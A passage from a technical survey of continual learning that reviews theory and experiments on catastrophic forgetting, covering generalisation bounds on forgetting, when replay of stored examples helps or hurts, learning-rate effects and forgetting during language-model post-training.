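Under this goal, a memory is valuable only if it improves later decisions. Forgetting information does no harm if it will never be useful again, and little harm if the learner can relearn it quickly when it is needed. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language but can pick it up again for a year-long project.

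A learner with unlimited computation and memory could retrain from scratch after every new example, so it would never have to choose between old and new information. A learner with limited computation may have to keep learning even if the rules of its world never change. Suppose electricity prices follow one pattern in each of two seasons. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but a network with room for only one can do no better than forget the old pattern and relearn the current one every time the season changes.

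Kumar and colleagues expect that finding the exact optimum of this objective is intractable even in simple environments, and they use it mainly to compare learners. The objective also ignores performance over any finite period, so a learner that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps gets the same score as one that performs well from the start, provided they behave identically afterwards.

#### When old data get in the way

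*To Retain or to Adapt* (Lanzillota, Samiei et al., 2026) measures when remembering helps under this kind of goal. It compares two extremes: a joint learner that trains on a mixture of the current task and all earlier ones, and an independent learner that resets its parameters at the start of each task and trains only on that task. Both make the same number of updates with the same batch size, and both are scored by their average performance on the current task throughout training.

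The joint learner's advantage has two parts:

$$\text{advantage}=(\delta_{\text{ind}}-\delta_{\text{joint}})-I .$$

Here $\delta$ is the average extra error a learner makes before it converges on the task, and $I$ is how much worse the joint learner is than the independent one after both have converged. The independent learner makes many early mistakes because it starts from scratch, but these matter less as the task gets longer, while $I$ does not shrink. If $I$ is positive on average, the joint learner makes more errors overall than the independent one once tasks are long enough.

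Suppose, for example, that starting from scratch causes 240 extra mistakes per task, and the joint learner's final accuracy is 4 percentage points lower. If each learner makes one prediction per step, the joint learner loses its advantage after $240/0.04=6{,}000$ steps.

Lanzillota and colleagues tested the two learners on three benchmarks. CLEAR has ten classes of photographs whose appearance changes gradually between 2004 and 2014, MD5 combines five unrelated image datasets, and MT10 has ten robot manipulation tasks. The table gives average accuracy for CLEAR and MD5 and average success rate for MT10.

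| Benchmark | Joint learner | Independent learner |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 68.1% | 46.5% |
| MD5 | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| MT10 | 27.4% | 51.4% |

Old photographs remained useful on CLEAR, though the joint learner's advantage fell from 22 points to about 10 when each task lasted four times as long. The independent learner did better on the other two benchmarks, although success rates on MT10 varied widely. Part of the joint learner's deficit may come from the fixed training budget, because by the fifth of five equally long tasks, only a fifth of its training data comes from the current task.

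In this account, joint training is the right goal if future tasks will resemble a random sample of past ones, and a worse goal the further tasks drift from those in the past. For squared-error problems in which the best parameters follow a random walk, Lanzillota and colleagues show that $I$ grows in proportion to the number of tasks. They propose that learners predict which tasks will come next and train for those. A first version of such a learner, which retains more than the independent learner but less than the joint one, beat both under controlled drift.

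These results depend on scoring only the current task, so the independent learner is not penalized for failing on every earlier one. Lanzillota and colleagues accept that joint training remains the standard where memory matters for other reasons. An average over time also gives little weight to tasks that return rarely. A medical classifier could score well after forgetting a disease that it sees once a year. Knoblauch and colleagues study a guarantee that covers every task, which would rule that out.

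## Can forgetting be bounded for a network that has actually been trained?

Kernel-based bounds require features that stay fixed, and bounds based on VC dimension are usually too loose to be useful for a deep network. PAC-Bayes and sample-compression bounds instead use a particular trained network's results on data to calculate an upper limit on its expected error.

### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

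Like Pentina and Lampert's bound for future tasks, a PAC-Bayes bound for a single task covers a randomised predictor and penalises its divergence from a prior. Let $P$ be the prior and $Q$ the distribution of the network's weights after training. If the loss lies between 0 and $K$ and there are $m$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L(Q)\le\hat L(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda K^2}{8m}.$$

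Here $L$ is the expected loss, $\hat L$ is the training loss, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the learner fixes before seeing the data. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ raises the bound because a predictor that moves far from the prior is more likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

Suppose a network has a training error of 2% on 10,000 examples, the divergence is 50 and $\delta$ is 5%. With $\lambda=2{,}000$, the middle term is $53/2{,}000$, or 2.65 percentage points, and the last term is 2.5 points. The error on new data is therefore at most about 7.1%. The table gives the bound for other cases, each with the best $\lambda$.

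| Examples | Divergence | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 102% |

The last bound is vacuous, since no error exceeds 100%. A bound of 52% is also useless if there are only two classes, because guessing achieves 50%. Bounds this large are common for large networks because the divergence adds up over the weights. If $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussian with the same spread, a weight that moves by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence. Moving all 89,610 weights of the small MNIST network that far gives a divergence of 44,805, which adds 150 percentage points to the error bound with 10,000 examples.

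A continual learner can keep the divergence small by using its model from the previous task as the prior for the next. With this prior, a similar argument also bounds the error on past tasks.

### A bound on the old task's loss

Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, bound the loss on task A after training on task B. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be the distributions over hypotheses after each task, and let $m$ now be the number of examples in B. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

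$$L_A(Q_B)\le\hat L_B(Q_B)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_B\Vert Q_A)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda K^2}{8m}+\underbrace{\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_A}e^{\lambda(L_A(h)-L_B(h))}}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

Subtracting $L_A(Q_A)$, the loss on A just after learning it, turns this into a bound on forgetting.

The bound is for A, but its right-hand side starts with the training loss on B. The proof writes the loss on A as the loss on B plus the difference between them. It then bounds the average of this difference under $Q_B$ using an exponential average under $Q_A$ and the divergence between the two distributions. This step works for any network and training method. The version Friedman and Meir published in 2026 restricts the claim to methods that store no old examples.

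The disagreement term measures task similarity. If the tasks are identical, it is zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. It can also be negative. Suppose the model after task A has a loss of 2% on A and 50% on B, so the disagreement is $-0.48$. Forgetting is still possible, because the model must change a lot to learn B. To bring the training loss on B down to 2%, the divergence divided by $\lambda$ has to be about 0.46 or more, which cancels the benefit of the negative term.

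The exponential average is sensitive to rare cases. If 1% of the hypotheses drawn from $Q_A$ do 0.1 worse on A than on B and the rest do equally well on both, the average difference is only 0.001. With $\lambda=2{,}000$, the disagreement is 0.098, close to the 0.1 it would be if every hypothesis did 0.1 worse on A.

#### When the order of tasks makes no difference

Friedman and Meir also analyse the Gibbs learner, which multiplies each hypothesis's probability by $e^{-\lambda\hat L}$ after every task and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If $\lambda$ is the same for every task, the final distribution doesn't depend on the order of the tasks.

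Suppose that hypotheses that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, so that these factors have non-negative covariance under the initial prior. Then, however many tasks follow, the expected loss on an old task is at most the loss of the untrained prior plus $\lambda K^2/8m$, where $m$ is that task's sample size. This guarantee is weak, since an untrained classifier with ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time.

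For two tasks, a covariance of at least $e^{-c}$ replaces the prior's loss with $c/\lambda$. With $c=10$ and 10,000 examples per task, the best bound is about 2.2%. But this would require roughly one in 22,000 networks drawn from the prior to fit both tasks almost perfectly before any training, which is implausible for image classifiers with random weights.

#### The algorithm and its measured bounds

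Since the disagreement does not depend on $Q_B$, the learner can ignore it during training. Friedman and Meir's algorithm chooses the distribution that minimises

$$\hat L_B(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_A)}{\lambda}.$$

With independent Gaussian weights, the divergence penalises a change in each weight in proportion to the squared change divided by the weight's previous variance. The method is therefore a form of regularisation that penalises changes to the most certain weights most strongly, and it needs to store only a mean and a variance for each weight.

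They tested it on sequences of 100 tasks with ten-dimensional Gaussian inputs. In each task, the network had to classify inputs by which side of a line they fell on in two of the ten dimensions. Across each sequence, the lines either stayed within 10° of a reference direction, turned gradually, or switched to a perpendicular direction halfway through. The tasks shared the network's hidden layers, but each had its own output head.

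| Tasks | Final loss on old tasks | Bound | Reported forgetting | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 3.2% | 5.3% | −11.5 | −9.4 |
| Gradual change | 2.8% | 4.8% | −10.6 | −8.6 |
| Perpendicular switch | 10.2% | 12.0% | −7.4 | −5.6 |

The bounds on the final loss were within about two percentage points of the measured values. The bounds on forgetting were equally close because the same earlier loss is subtracted from both the bound and the measured value. In 80-task versions of split and permuted MNIST, the bounds on the final loss tightened as more tasks arrived.

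The negative values would mean that later training improved the old tasks. Ordinary training without the penalty gave similar values, from −6.8 to −10.9, so these tests don't show that the penalty prevented catastrophic forgetting. The forgetting figures are also hard to reconcile with the other results. The paper describes its test loss as the average loss on each task just after learning it, which was 2.0% for similar tasks. A rise from 2.0% to 3.2% would be forgetting of +1.2 points, but the reported figure is −11.5.

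Computing the bound requires data that the algorithm can run without. The disagreement term includes the expected loss on old tasks, which Friedman and Meir estimated using test sets from those tasks. Anyone who still has those test sets can measure forgetting directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what allows forgetting, namely disagreement between the tasks and a large change in the model, than for guaranteeing that a learner that has discarded its old data has forgotten little.

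### Learning each new task well

A certificate that needs no old data is possible if it covers only the current task. Friedman and Meir, in *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning* (2026), add up the expected loss on each task just after the model has learned it. Writing $Q_i$ for the distribution after task $i$, their bound for $T$ tasks of $m$ examples has the form

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T L_i(Q_i)\le\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T\Big[\hat L_i(Q_i)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\Vert Q_{i-1})}{\lambda}\Big]+C(\lambda,m,T).$$

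The learner needs only the current data and the previous distribution to compute each term, and it can keep a running total. When tasks require similar models, the divergence stays small, so the learner needs less data.

Haddouche and Guedj proved PAC-Bayes bounds for online learning in 2022. In that setting, an adversary may choose every sample, so the next example need not resemble the earlier ones. In continual learning, the tasks may change in any way, but the samples within a task are drawn independently from one distribution. A sequence of 100 tasks with 1,000 examples each has at most 99 changes of distribution, whereas an online bound must allow for a change at each of the 100,000 examples. More examples per task therefore make the problem easier, which an online bound can't reflect.

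With unlimited tasks and samples, Friedman and Meir's bound on the average loss takes the lower of two losses on each new task: that of the best hypothesis for all earlier tasks together and that of the best hypothesis for the previous task alone. If every task can be solved perfectly and 1% of the labels change from one task to the next, the previous task's solution has an error of 1% on the new task. The long-run average loss is then at most 1%, even if the labels eventually no longer resemble those of the first task.

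Friedman and Meir report non-vacuous certificates on several image problems and tight bounds for the Gibbs learner on linear regression. These results concern plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, and do not explain or bound forgetting. A model can have zero cumulative loss even if it forgets each task as soon as the next one starts.

### Certificates from a few retained examples

Sample compression gives a bound for an ordinary, non-random network. Suppose a procedure rebuilds the trained network exactly from $k$ of its $n$ training examples. The other $n-k$ examples then act as a test set, because the network doesn't depend on them.

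The one complication is that the learner chose the $k$ examples after seeing all the data. There are $\binom nk$ possible choices, and a bad network might pass the test by luck for one of them. A network with error $p$ makes no mistakes on the remaining examples with probability $(1-p)^{n-k}$. Multiplying by the number of choices limits the chance that any of them produces such a lucky network. The guaranteed error is therefore the value of $p$ that solves

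$$\binom nk(1-p)^{n-k}=\delta\,\zeta(k),\qquad \zeta(k)=\frac{6}{\pi^2(k+1)^2},$$

where $\zeta(k)$ divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among the possible values of $k$. The table gives the result for 10,000 examples and 95% confidence.

| Retained examples | Guaranteed error, if the network makes no mistakes on the rest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% |
| 10 | 0.85% |
| 100 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 30% |

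A threshold on a line depends on only one example, the smallest with label 1, so its error is guaranteed to be at most 0.14%. The general VC bound gave 22% for the same number of examples. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so even a huge network has a low error bound if a few examples determine it.

#### Continual Pick-to-Learn

Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning*, build on Pick-to-Learn, a method that trains a network on as few examples as possible. Their continual version, CoP2L, handles each new task as follows:

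1. It starts from the previous model and calculates the loss on every example from the new task and the replay buffer. A weight, typically 25 when the model isn't given the task's identity, multiplies the loss on buffer examples so that the learner corrects mistakes on old tasks sooner.
2. It adds the few examples with the highest weighted loss to a training set and trains only on that set.
3. It repeats these steps until every other example has a low loss. For the new task, this means that the network gives more than half the probability to the correct class.
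4. It goes back to the round with the lowest bound for the new task, which may come before the network fits everything.
5. It refills the buffer, using a random sample of the examples it didn't select from the new task.

The theorem bounds the final model's loss on all tasks simultaneously. For each task, the bound combines the error on unselected examples with a complexity term that depends on the number of selected ones. Replay increases the complexity term because rebuilding the model requires knowing during which later task the learner selected each buffer example. In a sequence of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks with about 2,500 images each, selecting 100 of one task's images from the buffer adds $100\ln19/2{,}400$, or about 0.12, to the complexity term for this information alone.

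In the main experiments, Comeau and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only the layers on top. With a buffer of 2,000 images, the bounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were non-vacuous and followed the test error from task to task. They were tighter when the model was given the task's identity, and on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100. Features from a vision transformer gave tighter bounds than those from ResNet-50, probably because the classifier needed fewer training examples.

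The certificates didn't cost much accuracy. On class-incremental CIFAR-10 with the transformer, CoP2L reached 94.5% with 2.1 points of forgetting, compared with 94.0% and 6.1 for ordinary replay. In a sequence of 40 tasks from Tiny ImageNet it still forgot 36 points. A valid certificate would reflect such forgetting as a high limit on the final error, without identifying its cause. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to that sequence, because the pretraining data, ImageNet, include the Tiny ImageNet images. The rebuilt network therefore depends on more than the selected examples.)

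CoP2L trains with a small buffer, but checking the theorem's bound on an old task requires measuring the final model's error on all of that task's unselected training examples, so someone has to keep the full training sets, even if the learner can't use them. This could suit a company that archives its data for auditing, but not a learner that must delete its data for privacy.

### Replay and the size of the buffer

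Other bounds for replay use mutual information, which measures how much the trained weights reveal about the training data. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, consider a learner with $b$ stored examples and $n$ current ones. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, their first bound on the average difference between expected and training loss is

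$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{2(b+n)}},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the weights and these $b+n$ examples.

The theorem needs a correction because its expected loss weights all tasks equally, while the training loss weights them by their numbers of examples. Suppose every label is 0 in the old task and 1 in the current one, and an untrained model always outputs 1. Its parameters don't depend on the data, so $I$ and the bound are zero. But with a small buffer, its training error is close to zero, while its average error over the two tasks is 50%. The bound holds if the expected loss uses the same task weights as the training loss.

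Wen and colleagues also prove that the smallest buffer gives the tightest bound, but this is not a reason to use a small buffer. With the corrected weights, shrinking the buffer nearly removes the old tasks from the loss that the bound covers, so the bound can be tight even if the network severely forgets those tasks.

Later versions of the bounds replace the weights with the network's losses, which makes the information easier to estimate. In tests on split MNIST and CIFAR-10, these bounds followed the measured gap as the buffer and the current sample grew. Computing them requires fresh examples, including some from old tasks, to compare with the training examples.

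Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, give each task equal weight in both losses. With $m$ stored examples for each of $T-1$ old tasks, part of their bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{T-1}{m}+\frac1n} .$$

For ten tasks, 200 stored examples per old task and 5,000 current examples, the two fractions are 0.045 and 0.0002. Doubling the buffer would therefore nearly halve their sum, while adding current data would barely change it. In a simulation with a linear model, the gap between expected and training loss fell roughly as $m^{-0.44}$, close to the predicted $m^{-0.5}$.

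Another part of the bound covers drift, which occurs because the network adapts its features to the particular examples in the buffer. The stored examples then represent their task less well than they did as raw images. Measuring this drift requires the old task's full distribution, or a large sample from it.

Gong and colleagues state that the term containing the buffer size doesn't measure forgetting. They offer a more direct indicator, the alignment between the gradients on replayed and new examples, which can be estimated from the buffer and the current data alone. On Split CIFAR-100 with ordinary replay, alignment had a correlation of −0.95 with forgetting after they controlled for the position and age of the tasks. The correlation was close to zero for iCaRL, a replay method that also trains the network to reproduce its old outputs. Alignment may therefore help explain forgetting under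 some methods, but it isn't a general measure.

### Forgetting and the learning rate

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, split forgetting on new data into three parts. If $w_i$ is the model just after task $i$ and $w_T$ is the final model, then

$$L_i(w_T)-L_i(w_i)=\underbrace{L_i(w_T)-\hat L_i(w_T)}_{\text{later gap}}+\underbrace{\hat L_i(w_T)-\hat L_i(w_i)}_{\text{empirical forgetting}}+\underbrace{\hat L_i(w_i)-L_i(w_i)}_{\text{initial gap}} .$$

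Taheri and colleagues used a similar split for one kind of network and task. The new analysis applies to any network whose loss and gradient do not change too abruptly with the weights.

To bound the two gaps, Zheng and colleagues ask how much the model would change if one of task $i$'s $n$ training examples were different. Each training step uses one random example, so it picks the changed one with probability $1/n$. When that happens, the step can push the two versions of the model apart by at most $2\eta G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the largest possible gradient. If the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, later steps never increase the distance. Each gap is then at most

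$$\frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_t\eta_t,$$

where the sum covers only the steps on task $i$. Training on later tasks doesn't make this bound worse.

The learning-rate schedule determines the sum. The table compares three schedules with initial rate $c$, for the fifth task in a sequence with 1,000 steps per task.

| Schedule | Sum of learning rates on task 5 |
|---|---|
| Constant | $1{,}000c$ |
| Decays, but restarts with each task | $7.5c$ |
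| Decays throughout the sequence | $0.22c$ |

Continuous decay gives the smallest gap because the network hardly trains on the fifth task, where the sum is 3% of what it was on the first.

The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so later steps can magnify the effect of the changed example. With restarts, the bound on this magnification grows exponentially with the number of later tasks. When this bound becomes too large, the analysis instead uses a limit of $N/n$ for a loss between 0 and 1, where $N$ is the number of steps per task. This limit reaches 1 after a single pass through the data, which makes it vacuous from then on.

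The bound on empirical forgetting has a clearer interpretation. A small step on a new task changes the old training loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}},$$

where $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the gradients of the two losses. The step helps the old task if the gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they conflict. Zheng and colleagues add up these products over training and include a correction for curvature, which grows with the square of the learning rate. The exact sum requires the old training data at every step, though the experiments estimate it from stored samples.

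This part of the analysis explains forgetting best when the steps are small. On Split CIFAR-100, the sum of gradient products was close to the measured change when the learning rate decayed continuously. With a constant learning rate, the gradients agreed strongly overall, which by itself would predict improvement on old tasks, but forgetting was generally worse than with either decaying schedule. The curvature correction must therefore matter when the learning rate is constant, and the theory only gives a bound on its size.

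Continuous decay kept forgetting near zero but produced the lowest average accuracy of the three schedules. Gradient episodic memory, which prevents updates from conflicting with stored examples, gave the highest accuracy under the constant and restarting schedules. It lost this advantage under continuous decay because even ordinary training caused almost no forgetting and all the methods learned the new tasks poorly.

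## Do experiments with replay agree with the theories of memory?

Chen and colleagues proved that a continual learner can need memory that grows with the number of tasks, and Knoblauch and colleagues argued that an optimal learner needs perfect memory. Both results suggest that methods that keep past examples should beat methods that only constrain the weights, by a margin that grows with the number of tasks. Neither theorem strictly implies this, because a constraint on the weights takes up memory too. For linear regression with $d$ weights, *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) points out that storing an exact constraint takes about as much memory as storing $d$ examples.

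### The comparison from 2019

The papers on complexity cite *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), which compares the two kinds of method on five Split MNIST tasks and ten permuted MNIST tasks. In the class-incremental version of permuted MNIST, the network has to identify both the digit and the permutation. Deep generative replay trains a second network to produce images like those from earlier tasks, while iCaRL stores 2,000 of the earlier images. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one.

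| Method | Split, domain-incremental | Split, class-incremental | Permuted, domain-incremental | Permuted, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.2% | 19.9% | 78.5% | 17.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 64.0% | 20.0% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Deep generative replay | 95.7% | 90.8% | 95.1% | 92.2% |
| iCaRL | – | 94.6% | – | 94.9% |

Replay performed much better than the other methods whenever the network had to work out which task it faced. On domain-incremental permuted MNIST, where the network did not have to identify the task, elastic weight consolidation came within one percentage point of generative replay's accuracy.

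Replay did better because it lets the network compare old classes with new ones, not because it used more memory. The Split MNIST network has about 478,000 parameters, and elastic weight consolidation stores an old value and an importance for each of them after every task. At four bytes per number, that is 3.8 MB per task. iCaRL stores 3.5 MB in total, 1.6 MB for images and 1.9 MB for a copy of the old network. The experiment can't show whether replay's lead grows with the number of tasks, because each sequence had a fixed length.

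### Larger buffers and longer sequences

In more recent experiments, a larger buffer usually helps. *CLIFF* (2025) trains a model to identify flakes of two-dimensional materials. Raising the number of stored image crops from 20 to 100 per class lifted final accuracy from 41% to 63% and cut forgetting from 43 to 24 points. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since a larger buffer can also mean more updates. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026), a tenfold larger buffer raised the accuracy of one replay method from 76% to 88%. But the buffer then held 80 examples, and each class had only 100 training samples, so the method was close to ordinary joint training.

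Large buffers can also make learning worse. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) finds that a large buffer reduces forgetting on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 but makes the network worse at learning new tasks, because old data dominate its training. *CL$^2$GEC* (2025) tests language models that learn to correct Chinese grammar in one academic discipline after another. On most measures, the models did best with a buffer of 2% or 5% of the old data, and they sometimes did worse with 10%.

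Stored examples and constraints on the network can partly substitute for each other. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) combines replay with a penalty that keeps a network's internal representations stable. On Split MNIST and a similar benchmark with pictures of clothing, the penalty helped most when the replay buffer held few examples.

The best evidence on the effect of the number of tasks comes from *SuRe* (2025), which trains the language model T5-Large on a standard benchmark and on one with more tasks. It compares a replay method that prioritizes surprising examples with N-LoRA and OLieRA, which constrain the weight updates and store no examples.

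| Method | Standard benchmark | More tasks |
|---|---|---|
| N-LoRA | 78.8% | 72.4% |
| OLieRA | 79.6% | 72.6% |
| Replay, batches of 64 | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| Replay, batches of 8 | 77.7% | 75.2% |

Replay was slightly behind on the standard benchmark and three to five points ahead on the longer one, which fits the prediction. But these are only two benchmarks, and they differ in the tasks themselves as well as in the number of tasks.

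Replay may do more than reduce forgetting. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) argues that it also helps by training the network on examples from different tasks together, which can improve the network's features even when it would have forgotten nothing without replay.

### Replay during or after new learning

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, ask when a learner should replay its stored examples. In concurrent replay, the learner mixes them with the new data, while in sequential replay it fits the new task first and then revisits the old tasks one at a time. The analysis uses Lin and colleagues' linear regression setting, in which each task $i$ has its own true weight vector $w_i^*$ and error is the squared distance from it.

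For two tasks, forgetting has the same form under both schedules:

$$F=c_1\lVert w_1^*\rVert^2+c_2\lVert w_1^*-w_2^*\rVert^2+\text{noise}.$$

Concurrent replay has a smaller $c_1$ than sequential replay but a larger $c_2$. It therefore works better if the tasks are similar and the labels have little noise, while sequential replay works better if the tasks are different enough.

The noise-free case is simple enough to work out in full. Let the model have $p$ weights, $n$ examples per task and $M$ stored examples, and let $D=\lVert w_1^*-w_2^*\rVert^2$. If the true vectors have length 1, the expected final error on the old task is

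$$\Big(1-\frac np\Big)\Big(1-\frac{n+M}p\Big)+\frac np\Big(1+\frac{M}{p-n-M-1}\Big)D$$

with concurrent replay, and

$$\Big(1-\frac Mp\Big)\Big[\Big(1-\frac np\Big)^2+\frac np D\Big]$$

with sequential replay. The table applies these formulas to a model with 100 weights, 40 examples per task and 20 stored examples.

| Angle between the true vectors | No replay | Concurrent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
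| 0° | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 30° | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 60° | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 90° | 1.16 | 1.45 | 0.93 |

Sequential replay comes last, so it removes a fraction $M/p$ of the remaining error on the old task. Concurrent replay has to fit both tasks' examples at once. If the tasks conflict and there are nearly as many examples as weights, an exact fit requires large weight changes, which make predictions on new inputs worse. At 60°, concurrent replay does worse on the old task than no replay. If there were 1,000 weights and the number of examples stayed the same, this would not happen at any angle.

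The theory assumes that the learner has not trained on the stored examples before. In practice, a buffer holds examples the learner has already trained on, so the theory probably overstates how much replay helps.

#### Tests with a deep network

Deng and colleagues tested a hybrid of the two schedules on a ResNet-18 that was given the task's identity. The hybrid replays most old tasks concurrently with the new task, but replays the least similar one afterwards, measuring similarity by the angle between loss gradients. The table compares the hybrid with fully concurrent replay.

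| Benchmark | Accuracy, concurrent | Accuracy, hybrid | Forgetting, concurrent | Forgetting, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 86.2% | 87.3% | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 68.4% | 69.9% | 14.6 | 11.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 tasks | 61.1% | 63.3% | 13.3 | 9.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 tasks, one with corrupted images | 52.7% | 55.1% | 15.2 | 1.9 |

Corrupting one task's images made the tasks less similar and increased the hybrid's advantage, as the theory predicts. However, the large drop in forgetting in the last row overstates the benefit. Judging from the figures, average accuracy just after learning each task fell from about 65% to 57%, so the hybrid network had less to forget. The 2.4-point gain in final accuracy is a better measure.

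With 20 tasks instead of five, the hybrid's lead in accuracy grew to 4.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on Tiny ImageNet. Concurrent replay also remained accurate over the longer sequence, reaching 68.0% on CIFAR-100, though each task then had fewer classes to tell apart.

### How replay can increase forgetting

Replay can increase forgetting even when tasks do not conflict. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues proved this for linear regression in which the labels have no noise and one weight vector fits every task.

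For instance, suppose the weights start at zero, and the first task has two examples, $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, both with label 0. The second task has one example, $(0,1,0)$, with label 1. Without replay, the weights after the second task are $(0,1,0)$. The output on $(1,0,0)$ is still correct, but the output on $(1,1,1)$ is 1 instead of 0.

Suppose the learner replays $(1,1,1)$ during the second task. The smallest weight change that fits both examples gives the weights $(-0.5,1,-0.5)$. This corrects the output on $(1,1,1)$ but introduces an error on another old example, $(1,0,0)$, where the output becomes $-0.5$.

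The exchange is harmful if the second example is more common. If 100 old tasks contain $(1,0,0)$ and one contains $(1,1,1)$, the average squared error per task is 0.01 without replay and 0.25 with it. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues use this idea to build sequences in which forgetting vanishes without replay but stays large with it.

Even when the replayed examples are chosen at random, replay increases expected forgetting for some pairs of nearly aligned tasks. Replay adds constraints to the second task, which can increase a very small angle between the tasks towards 45°, the angle at which a single pass causes the most forgetting.

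Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also show that replay does no harm if the learner would have forgotten nothing without it. For two tasks, replay also does no harm on average over random true weights if the smallest principal angle between the directions that the tasks leave undetermined is at least 45°. A large enough buffer eliminates forgetting in this setting, so the harm comes from replaying too few examples.

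Replay also sometimes increased forgetting in a small neural network trained on class-incremental Split MNIST. Replay always helped when the network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7. When it learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. These buffers are very small, so the result isn't evidence against replaying hundreds of examples.

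### When keeping every example is not enough

With full replay, the learner keeps all its old data and trains on them again during every new task. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) proves that a network can still forget.

In this model, each input has two parts. One is $\alpha_m y\,v_m$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$), $v_m$ is the feature that identifies the classes in task $m$, and $\alpha_m$ is the strength of the signal. The other is random noise. A network can fit its training examples by learning the feature or by memorising the noise in each example, but only learning the feature helps on new data.

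Whether the network classifies task $k$ correctly after $m$ tasks depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_{p=1}^{m}\alpha_p^3\,A_{p,k}}{(\sigma\sqrt d)^3},$$

where $A_{p,k}$ is the overlap between the features of tasks $p$ and $k$, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $d$ is the input dimension. The cubes come from the network's activation function, $z^3$, so a task with twice the signal strength counts eight times as much.

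If the ratio is large enough, the network keeps the task. It can also learn a task that it failed to learn at first, once related tasks have added enough signal. If the ratio is too small, the network may learn a task and then forget it as it memorises noise during later training. (The published conditions for forgetting and for retention overlap, so the theorem doesn't draw a sharp line between them.)

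Order matters because early tasks take part in more rounds of training. Some of the conditions multiply the contribution of task $p$ by $1-(p-1)/k$. For the third task ($k=3$), the weights are 1 for the first task, 2/3 for the second and 1/3 for the third. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend putting tasks with strong signals first, which also helps the network learn weaker ones.

The experiments testing this used three synthetic tasks and a two-layer network with 10 hidden units. Putting the strongest task first helped the weaker tasks when the features overlapped by 0.3 or 0.7, but made little difference at 0.1. In another run, with weak signals and almost unrelated features, the network learned the first task and then forgot it, even though it trained on that task's examples throughout. An appendix adds a check on CIFAR-100.

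This result is compatible with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, whose learner has unlimited examples and computing time. Each synthetic task had only 10 or 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, and gradient descent may not find the solution that generalises.

### Old and new behaviour in language models

Developers usually train a language model on general text first and then adapt it in a stage called post-training. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, represent the old and new behaviour as two probability distributions over outputs, $p_o$ and $p_n$. The target and the trained model are both mixtures:

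$$p_\alpha=\alpha\,p_o+(1-\alpha)\,p_n,\qquad q_\beta=\beta\,q_o+(1-\beta)\,q_n .$$

The model can forget in two ways. The weight $\beta$ on the old behaviour can fall to zero, or the old component $q_o$ can drift away from $p_o$.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example outputs, minimises the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\Vert\text{model})$. If the data are all new and the two distributions do not overlap, the part of this divergence that depends on $\beta$ is

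$$\ln\frac1{1-\beta}.$$

This is 0.69 at $\beta=0.5$, 0.11 at $\beta=0.1$ and zero at $\beta=0$. Training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model starts with a perfect copy of it. Replay prevents this by adding old data to the training data. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data is old, the best $\beta$ is $\lambda$.

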